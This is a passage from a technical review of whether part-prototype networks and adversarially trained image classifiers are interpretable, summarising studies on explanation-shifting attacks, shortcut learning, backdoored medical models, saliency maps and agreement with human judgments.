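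Later models changed the prototype layer. PIP-Net stores no prototype vectors. Each number in a region's embedding measures the presence of one prototype, and training encourages two altered views of the same region to activate the same prototype. Its final weights can't be negative, so a prototype can only count in favour of a class. ProtoViT uses a vision transformer, and each of its prototypes consists of up to four small patches that can match separate places in the image. A deep version of CBC keeps PIP-Net's embedding network but can also count the absence of a component as evidence. Saralajew and colleagues list these clean accuracies on CUB:

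| Model | Embedding network | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.3% |
| ProtoPool | ResNet-50 | 85.5% |
| ProtoViT | CaiT-XXS-24 | 85.8% |
| Deep CBC | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 87.8% |

ProtoPool is a variant of ProtoPNet whose classes share prototypes. Only PIP-Net and deep CBC use the same embedding network, so differences between any other pair of models may not come from the prototypes.

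### Moving a bird's head to its stomach

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that these explanations make sense to people only if the network's similarities agree with human ones. Regions that the network scores as similar should look similar to a person, and vice versa. They found cases that broke each of these conditions.

The "head on stomach" experiment started with a photograph that ProtoPNet classified correctly and a prototype that matched a sensible place, such as the bird's head. It then used PGD to search for a change of at most 8/255 per pixel that lowered the prototype's similarity at the head and raised it elsewhere. People could not see the change and the network still predicted the right species, but the head prototype now matched the stomach.

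The new similarities were often 4 or more, which Hoffmann and colleagues describe as very high. By ProtoPNet's formula, a similarity of 4 corresponds to a distance of about 0.14 between the embedding and the prototype, while two embeddings of 128 numbers between 0 and 1 can be up to 11.3 apart. The attack had therefore brought the stomach's embedding very close to that of a head.

To measure how often this works, they attacked 200 correctly classified photographs per network. An attack succeeded if it moved at least one of the five best-matching prototypes to another region. They also trained ProtoPNets adversarially, with one-step attacks, and measured robust accuracy with ten steps of PGD at 8/255:

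| Embedding network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Explanation moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 75.8% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3% | 15.8% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 79.6% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8% | 24.2% | 27.0% |

An attack counted as successful if it moved one prototype out of five, even to a region right next to the old one, so the success rate of 99.5% doesn't mean that almost every explanation became absurd. Adversarial training cut the rate by about two thirds, but clean accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points.

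### Compression as a hidden clue

In the other experiment, which needed no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues chose half of the bird species at random and saved their training photographs as heavily compressed JPEG files. Such a difference in compression could arise by accident if the photographs of different species came from different sources. The compression leaves artefacts that people barely notice.

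Three ProtoPNets reached 80% to 82% accuracy when the test photographs had the same pattern of compression, but only 45% to 50% on the original, uncompressed photographs. If the networks did equally well on the species whose photographs hadn't changed, their accuracy on the other half must have fallen to between 9% and 18%.

The networks had evidently learned to use the artefacts as a clue to the species, but their explanations did not reveal this. They showed a matching wing or head, and removing the artefacts sharply reduced the similarity, although the two versions of the photograph looked alike. An ordinary network would probably have learned the same shortcut, so the result counts against ProtoPNet mainly because its explanations are supposed to reveal such shortcuts.

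Compressing randomly chosen training photographs from all species largely fixed the problem. Accuracy was then 75% to 77% on the partly compressed test set and 76% to 78% on the original one. The similarities also became less erratic, though some unexplained changes remained.

### Whether the highlighted region is the right one

Hoffmann and colleagues illustrated many of their findings with selected photographs. In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) created scores for two of the concerns, using the labelled positions of 15 body parts in the CUB photographs. They drew a box around the place where each prototype matched best and checked which body parts were inside it.

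The consistency score is the share of prototypes whose box contains the same body part in at least 80% of the test photographs of their species. The stability score is how often the box contains the same parts before and after someone adds noise to the photograph. These are the ranges over five embedding networks, with random noise:

| Model | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10–22% | 20–29% |
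| ProtoPNet | 15–32% | 54–60% |
| TesNet | 47–63% | 58–68% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 57–72% | 64–72% |

By this measure, at least two thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes do not stand for one particular body part. Huang and colleagues improved the scores by making the network's deep layers preserve more of the spatial layout of its early layers, and by letting each prototype contribute only to its own class. With a ResNet-34, the layout change raised consistency only from 67.5% to 70.6% and stability from 69.9% to 72.1%. Most of the improvement over ProtoPNet had already come from a better basic training set-up.

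They found that more accurate part-prototype networks generally had higher scores, and concluded that interpretability and accuracy need not conflict. Random noise is a weak test of stability for the same reason it is a weak test of robust accuracy, but they report that noise from PGD gave consistent results.

*Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) attached prototypes to networks that had already gone through ordinary training. With four embedding networks, these models scored 11 to 24 points higher on stability than earlier part-prototype networks, which raises doubt about what the earlier networks' special training adds.

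A box can also mislead without moving, because in a deep network the embedding of one region depends on pixels from a much larger area. The highlighted region may therefore not contain what caused the match. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) test for this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* by attacking only the pixels outside the box. If the box contains what caused the match, the attack should have no effect. They measure how far the box moves, how much the similarity falls, how many prototypes of other classes overtake the original one, and how much accuracy changes. In one of their examples, changing only the pixels outside the box reduced the similarity by 75%.

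As with attacks on the class, a bad result on this benchmark is conclusive but a good one is not.

Sacha and colleagues also propose an alignment penalty. During training, the network processes each photograph twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region hidden. The penalty grows with the difference between the two similarity maps. They report that the penalty reduced the misalignment of existing models.

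*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) compares ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net using 22 measures. These cover whether the highlighted area includes everything relevant, whether prototypes differ from each other, whether they fall on the object or the background, how many prototypes a decision involves, and whether matches survive small changes to the image. To test stability, the evaluation slightly changes each image's brightness, contrast and colour and adds mild noise, blur and compression. PIP-Net was the most stable, as expected, since it is trained to give altered views of an image the same prototypes. None of the changes was a worst-case attack, so the ranking might differ against an attacker.

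### Birds explained by cars

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, altered the model instead of the image. They took ProtoViT models trained on CUB, replaced every prototype with a region from a photograph of a car, and retrained the final layer. They chose the car regions whose embeddings best matched the original prototypes. They also did this with photographs of bird species that are not in CUB. The table gives clean accuracy on the CUB test photographs:

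| Embedding network | Original prototypes | Other bird species | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

The best model lost only 1.5 points of accuracy and almost matched the 85.8% published for ProtoViT. Its accuracy was nearly the same with cars as with unfamiliar birds. In a DeiT-Small model, the strongest evidence for one species was the similarity between the bird's eye and a car headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4.

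The final layer can distinguish species only if their similarities to the prototypes differ, and the embedding of a headlight can apparently provide those differences as well as the embedding of an eye. This suggests that a prototype's picture explains less of the decision than it seems to. When the picture shows a bird, people easily think of a plausible reason for the match, and Baniecki and Biecek warn that this confirmation bias can hide the problem. A user would immediately notice prototypes that show cars, but might not notice ones that show the wrong birds.

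Baniecki and Biecek also planted backdoors in PIP-Net models for medical images. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone with access to a model's training builds into it. The model works normally unless an image contains a particular mark, called a trigger. In models that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, the trigger was a small patch in a corner of the image, and it changed 82% to 91% of the predictions. Accuracy on images without the patch fell by 0.1 to 4.8 percentage points.

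The explanations often did not reveal the attack. In many of the published examples, the highlighted regions were almost the same with and without the patch, and none of them covered it. Inspecting all the model's prototypes would not reveal the attack either, because the images that illustrate them contain no triggers. In another version of the attack, the explanation changed to show convincing but false evidence for the new answer.

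The figures of 82% to 91% measure how often the trigger changed the prediction, not how often it stayed hidden. In some published cases the explanation highlighted the patch, so it is unclear how often a careful doctor would miss it. The attack also requires much more access than an ordinary adversarial example, but it matters because people might choose a part-prototype network to catch this kind of tampering.

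### A stable class and a stable explanation

ProtoPNet's predicted class can be robust to an attack that changes its explanation. The class score depends on each prototype's highest similarity to any part of the image, regardless of where that part is, but the explanation shows its location.

Suppose each of two species has one prototype with a weight of 1. The correct species' prototype has a similarity of 6 at the bird's head, and the other species' prototype has a similarity of 1. If an attack lowers the first prototype's similarity at the head to 2 and raises its similarity at the stomach to 6, the scores are still 6 and 1. The predicted class stays the same, but the explanation is now wrong, as in the head-on-stomach experiment.

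Now suppose two prototypes both match the head, with similarities of 4.0 and 3.9. A tiny change that swaps these values changes the predicted class, although both prototypes still match the same place about as strongly as before. The skin-lesion models with hidden triggers are an extreme case, since they were trained to keep their explanations the same while the class changed.

Explanation stability and prediction stability also differ in milder tests. When Schlinge and colleagues removed ProtoPNet's background prototypes, the ranking of the remaining prototypes became slightly more stable on birds and cars, but the predicted classes did not become more stable. A high stability score is therefore not evidence of high robust accuracy, or vice versa.

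A limit on how far pixel changes can move the embedding, like the one Khan and colleagues trained for, could help preserve both the predicted class and the region each prototype matches. If no allowed change moves any region's embedding by more than m, a prototype will keep matching the same region when that region is closer to it than every other region by more than 2m. Keeping the class also requires a large enough gap between the class scores, so someone who wants a certificate for the explanation would have to compute it separately.

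### Robust accuracy with and without part prototypes

None of these studies compares the robust accuracy of part-prototype networks with that of ordinary networks built on the same embedding network. Hoffmann and colleagues measured 0% robust accuracy for ProtoPNets with ordinary training but did not attack plain ResNets. Saralajew and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on shallow models. Baniecki and Biecek say they could not run PIP-Net and ProtoViT on standard robustness benchmarks because there are no versions trained on ImageNet.

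Such a comparison would need perturbations smaller than 8/255, because an ordinarily trained ResNet would probably also have a robust accuracy close to 0% at 8/255.

### Partly interpretable

Critics of part-prototype networks generally accept that the similarities determine the class, but object that nobody can follow how the embedding network computes them. Saralajew and colleagues therefore call deep prototype models, including their own deep CBC, partially interpretable at best.

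Saralajew and colleagues also find that PIP-Net's final sum, which is supposed to be easy to read, has the same weakness as an unrestricted RBF network. Its weights average 14.1 for the blue jay but 8.7 for the green jay. In one example, PIP-Net classified a fish crow as a common raven because a weaker match with a hooked beak had a larger weight than the best match, a patch of feathers that correctly indicated a crow. When they forced the weights for each class to be positive and sum to 1, accuracy on CUB fell to 28.6%. When they also let the absence of a prototype count as evidence, accuracy rose to deep CBC's 87.8%, so a more readable final layer need not be less accurate.

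Baniecki and Biecek call part-prototype networks "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". They consider prototypes useful for visualizing a network and questioning its reasoning, but not a reason to trust it more than an ordinary network in high-stakes decisions. They suggest concept bottleneck models instead, which predict concepts that people have named and labelled, such as wing colour, and then derive the class from them. However, they knew of no attempts to plant backdoors in concept bottleneck models, so the case for the security of these models is mostly theoretical.

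Hoffmann and colleagues are more favourable to prototypes. They present their results as a call for caution and do not dispute that the explanations are generally useful. They worry most about fields such as medical imaging, where a false match is harder to spot than in a picture of a bird.

Judging by the experiments, "partly interpretable" describes ProtoPNet quite well. Users can see which matches produced a score and check the addition, which they can't do with an ordinary network. But they would not have learned from the explanations that the network relied on JPEG artefacts.

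It is hard to say how much this partial view helps people. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, surveyed 53 papers on part-prototype models and found no agreement on how to evaluate their explanations. They list adversarial attacks among the obstacles to safe use, a category of problems for which none of the surveyed papers offered a solution. Tests with domain experts on real tasks are rare because they take so much money and effort.

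## Whether robust networks are easier to interpret

Part-prototype networks build their explanations into the architecture, but an attacker can still change those explanations. Other researchers claim that robustness and interpretability support each other in ordinary networks. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) suggested that networks that are easy to interpret may also be hard to fool, and vice versa.

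Depending on the study, "interpretable" can mean that a map of the influential pixels looks sensible to people, that the features inside the network are cleanly separated, or that the network sorts images the way people do. A network can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### What an input gradient shows

An input gradient gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the network's output changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. Researchers display it as an image called a saliency map. For a linear classifier the gradient is the list of weights, but for a deep network it differs from image to image and describes only the effect of tiny changes to the image.

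The gradient can miss the reason for a decision. Suppose a score equals twice the brightness of one pixel, up to a maximum of 1. At a brightness of 0.9, the score is at its maximum and the gradient is zero, even though that pixel alone determines the score.

Attacks such as FGSM use the same gradient. If g is the gradient of the loss, a small change v raises the loss by about g·v. The worst change of size ε therefore raises it by about

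$$\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1\ \text{ under } \ell_\infty,\qquad \varepsilon\,\|g\|_2\ \text{ under } \ell_2 .$$

Training against small changes to the input pushes the gradient with respect to that input to be small. But halving every entry of the gradient would leave the saliency map looking the same once it is rescaled for display. The map becomes more readable only if the relative sizes of the entries change, which robustness doesn't guarantee.

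A readable map can also be unrelated to the decision. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites Srinivas and Fleuret's 2021 result that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy. One way is to add the same function w·x, where w can be any picture, to the score of every class. This adds w to every score's gradient but leaves the class probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on differences between scores.

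*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* argues that robust classifiers resist such manipulation because their training uses the gradients. That argument can't apply to this trick, which leaves the loss unchanged on attacked images too. The trick can still change the gradients of a single class's score, though not the gradients of the loss.

### The early evidence

Tsipras and colleagues, who proved that robustness and accuracy can conflict, also reported what they called unexpected benefits of robustness. They displayed the loss gradients of networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features.

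They then made adversarial examples with much larger changes than those used in training. On Restricted ImageNet, the ℓ∞ limit was 0.25, fifty times the training limit. The altered images for the robust networks often looked like members of another class, while those for the ordinary networks looked like noisy versions of the originals.

The researchers' explanation is that people ignore small pixel changes, so a network trained to ignore them too should rely on features closer to the ones people use. Their evidence was a set of pictures they judged by eye, and they called the experiments exploratory.

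Ross and Doshi-Velez had made a similar observation with a different training method. They penalized the gradient directly:

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_2^2 .$$

Drucker and Le Cun proposed this penalty in 1992 to improve generalization. It made small networks more resistant to FGSM images built to fool other models. This resistance is weaker than white-box robustness, because the penalized networks still seemed vulnerable to attacks aimed at them directly.

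In a pilot study, 11 people looked at images of digits that an attack had altered and wrote down the most plausible and second most plausible labels for each. Every altered image had caused its network to give a label chosen by the attacker. The table gives the share of images for which people picked the attacker's label first, and the share for which they found the network's mistake reasonable.

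| Network | MNIST, people fooled | MNIST, mistake reasonable | SVHN, people fooled | SVHN, mistake reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0% | 26.0% | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| Defensive distillation | 0.0% | 23.5% | 1.7% | 25.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 16.4% | 41.8% | 46.3% | 81.5% |

The penalized network did best on every measure, but the evidence is weak. The differences from the ordinary network in the rate of unreasonable mistakes had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08. A mistake counted as reasonable if people could not recognize any digit in the image, so an attack that ruined the image improved the score. People also judged attacked images rather than explanations. Ross and Doshi-Velez compared the saliency maps only by eye and said they could make no quantitative claims about them.

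Ross and Doshi-Velez, who trained on a mixture of clean images and one-step attacks, found that adversarial training seemed to improve the maps only slightly. Tsipras and colleagues, who used PGD, saw a large improvement.

### Do people find the maps better?

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) ran a test that had been missing. They trained the same architectures with ordinary training, with adversarial training, and with adversarial training plus a block that blurs the network's internal feature maps, keeping the other training settings the same.

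Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision viewed saliency maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images without being told which network each map came from. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it was enough to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. They also picked the easiest to understand of three maps shown side by side.

| Training | Sufficient | Trust | Picked as most comprehensible |
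|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Adversarial training raised both ratings by about a point, which is good evidence that it makes saliency maps look better to people. However, a rating of 3 is only the middle of the scale, and some students described the adversarially trained networks' maps as sharper but incomplete.

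The ratings don't show that people understood the networks better, since nobody had to predict what a network would do. People also trusted the adversarially trained network more, even though it classified only 80.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 90.9% for the ordinary network.

A separate test measured faithfulness, or how much the prediction depends on the highlighted pixels. It removed those pixels and recorded how much accuracy dropped, so a higher score is better. For plain gradients, adversarial training changed the score from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, and left it at 0.13 on Imagenette. These maps looked much better to people but were hardly more faithful. With integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a black image to the real one, the score rose by 0.07 on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, but did not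 rise on Fashion-MNIST.

The results for stability were also mixed. When Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the image, the robust networks' maps changed less. But the maps changed more relative to the change in the network's output, which the researchers count as a loss of stability. This could be partly because the measure divides by the change in the output, and a robust network's output changes less.

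### Why the gradients change

Bhusal and colleagues changed only the training, so adversarial training caused the better ratings in their experiment. Other ways of making a network robust might not have the same effect.

Robust networks tend to have sparse gradients, in which most entries are close to zero, so their saliency maps highlight a few pixels on a plain background. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, trace this sparsity to the choice of distance. Training against ℓ∞ changes in effect penalizes the ℓ1 size of the gradient, as the formula for the worst change suggests. The gradients (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same ℓ2 size, but their ℓ1 sizes are 1 and 1.41, so an ℓ1 penalty favours the sparse one.

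Their proof applies to two-class networks with one hidden layer, trained with a close variant of adversarial training, as the perturbation size shrinks to zero. Experiments with larger networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet agreed with it. Gradients were sparser even when the training perturbations were small enough that the networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, training against ℓ2 perturbations did not increase sparsity.

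Sparsity therefore seems to result from the ℓ∞ threat model rather than from robustness in general. But it can't fully explain the apparent interpretability of robust networks, because Tsipras and colleagues also used ℓ2-trained networks to make images that resembled other classes.

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) summarizes an explanation that could cover both distances. Some changes to a realistic image produce another realistic image, while others produce an image that no camera would. If a classifier is more robust to the unrealistic changes than to the realistic ones, its gradient must point mostly along the realistic ones, so a map of the gradient looks like a plausible change to the object.

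Both explanations depend on properties of images. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that for other types of data, robust features may not match patterns people can perceive, and adversarial training can make explanations less faithful.

### Features inside the network

A network can represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. Researchers call this superposition. It makes individual neurons hard to interpret because a single neuron responds to unrelated things.

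*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) looked for superposition in ImageNet networks with ordinary training and with adversarial training at three ℓ2 perturbation sizes. Superposition in real networks can't be measured directly, so the paper used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few entries in a large dictionary of features, which should be easier if fewer of the layer's features overlap. The autoencoders rebuilt the robust networks' activity more accurately than the ordinary networks'.

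This fits the idea that robust networks have less superposition, but *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests that they have less simply because they use less information. In small artificial models, adversarial training made the network drop the features that an attacker could easily overwrite, which left fewer features to fit into the same neurons. In the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, losing this same information lowers accuracy. The 2026 paper leaves open whether real networks become easier to interpret as a result.

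The effect may also depend on the task. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that adversarial training makes networks with simple tasks and plenty of capacity use more features.

### Robust networks and human categories

If robust networks relied on the same features as people, they should also categorize ambiguous images as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this with four robust ImageNet networks (ResNet-101, ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L), all adversarially trained against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255.

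The test used images on which two of the networks disagree. For each pair of networks and each ordered pair of classes, such as golden retriever and lion, the researchers searched for an image x that one network confidently put in class A and the other in class B, by minimizing

$$-\log f_1(A\mid x)-\log f_2(B\mid x).$$

They searched over the inputs of BigGAN, a network trained to generate ImageNet-like photographs, so that every image contained something like an object. Changing pixels freely could have produced meaningless patterns. The search needed no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it. They generated three images for each combination of six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of classes, for a total of 1,008.

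Sixty people then saw 168 images each. For each image, they chose between the two classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Ten people judged each image. A network's answer was whichever of the two classes it scored higher.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The four networks with people, on images made to split them from another network | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four with people, on images made with the other networks | 64.6–72.0% |
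| 17 other robust networks with people, on all images | 60.7–73.2% |
| One person with another | 81.3% |
| One person with the majority of the other nine | 85.9% |

The first row looks the worst for the networks, since a coin flip would score 50%. People were not just guessing, because even on images where all ten agreed, the networks matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

But the average of the four scores had to be 50%, because the two networks give opposite answers on each image and every human response matches exactly one of them. Individual scores could still vary. In simulations where people's choices followed one network's preferences, that network scored about 86%. The result shows that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. It is not evidence that robust networks in general agree with people only by chance.

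The 17 other networks give a fairer estimate, because the researchers didn't use them to make or select the images. On average, they agreed with a person 67.3% of the time, 14 percentage points less than two people agreed with each other. But robust networks disagree about these images, so agreement on ordinary photographs would presumably be much higher.

Among the 17 networks, agreement was not significantly correlated with robust accuracy, clean accuracy or size, with correlations ranging from −0.31 to 0.15. With so few networks, the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The networks also differed in architecture, training method and data, so Reznik and colleagues make no causal claims about the differences between them.

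They attribute the mismatch to the narrow training goal. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer the same within 4/255 of each training image, but not where one category should end and another begin farther away. People judge images in those regions consistently, but the training does not push networks toward the same judgments. Reznik and colleagues suggest training that also models what the images of each class look like.

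The study included no ordinary networks, so it can't show whether robustness brings a network closer to people. A 2020 experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10, cited by Reznik and colleagues, suggests that it does. When researchers made images that a robust network and an ordinary one classified differently, people tended to agree with the robust one. The resemblance also has practical uses. *L-WISE* (2024) used robust networks to enhance photographs of animals, which people then classified more accurately.

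### Training on parts that people can name

Ross and Doshi-Velez also suggested that interpretable models may be hard to fool. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *PartImageNet++ Dataset* by teaching a network about the parts of objects, such as a hammer's handle and head.

Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours outlining parts in 100 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, producing 406,364 outlines. Li and colleagues trained a segmentation network on these outlines and used it to label parts in the remaining training images. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 with small extra layers that predicted the parts from the network's internal features at three resolutions. The loss was the classification loss plus the error in the predicted parts.

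As a baseline, they trained the same network in the same way without the parts. In another version, the extra layers predicted only the outline of the whole object. They also tested a two-stage design from earlier work, in which a small classifier decides from the predicted parts. The table gives accuracy on 10,000 images, under AutoAttack for the attacked ones:

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ1 75 | ℓ2 2 |
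|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.1% | 38.1% | 12.6% | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| With object outlines | 67.5% | 37.3% | – | 6.0% | 23.6% |
| With parts | 67.8% | 39.1% | 13.6% | 6.2% | 24.3% |
| Two-stage, decides from parts | 67.3% | 38.7% | 13.0% | – | – |

Training with part labels improved every score, but by only 1 point under the attack used in training. The largest gain was 2.7 points under ℓ2, and training with object outlines alone gave 2.0 of those, so most of that gain seems to come from information about the object's location rather than its parts. Under ℓ∞, outlines alone did slightly worse than the baseline, so the part labels themselves may have helped there. When the automatic labels were removed and only the human annotations were used, clean accuracy fell to 65.5% and robust accuracy to 33.0%, possibly because the network overfitted to the annotated images.

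The part-trained network isn't interpretable in the way a prototype classifier is, because Li and colleagues remove the extra layers after training, which leaves an ordinary ResNet-50 that doesn't show which parts it detected. The experiment therefore tests whether concepts that people understand are useful for training. The two-stage model is closer to being interpretable, but its robust accuracy was only 0.6 points above the baseline, and it has more than twice as many parameters as the part-trained network.

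Li and colleagues also warn that the reported accuracy of ROCK, an earlier part-based model, could be too high (34.2% at 4/255, on 125 categories). ROCK predicts an object's parts, then classifies the object by comparing those parts with human knowledge about each object. The comparison is not differentiable, which can cause gradient masking and so inflate the measured accuracy.

They also compared the mistakes their networks and people made on distorted images, using a measure called error consistency. It is zero if a network and a person share no more mistakes than expected by chance.

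| Training | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.195 |
| With parts | 0.204 |
| Adversarial | 0.252 |
| Adversarial with parts | 0.261 |

Adversarial training raised the score by 0.057 and parts by 0.009. This comparison of robust and ordinary training is more direct than the study by Reznik and colleagues could make. It supports the view that adversarial training makes a network's errors more like people's. But most of the gap remains, and the results from the 17 robust networks don't suggest that more robustness would close it.
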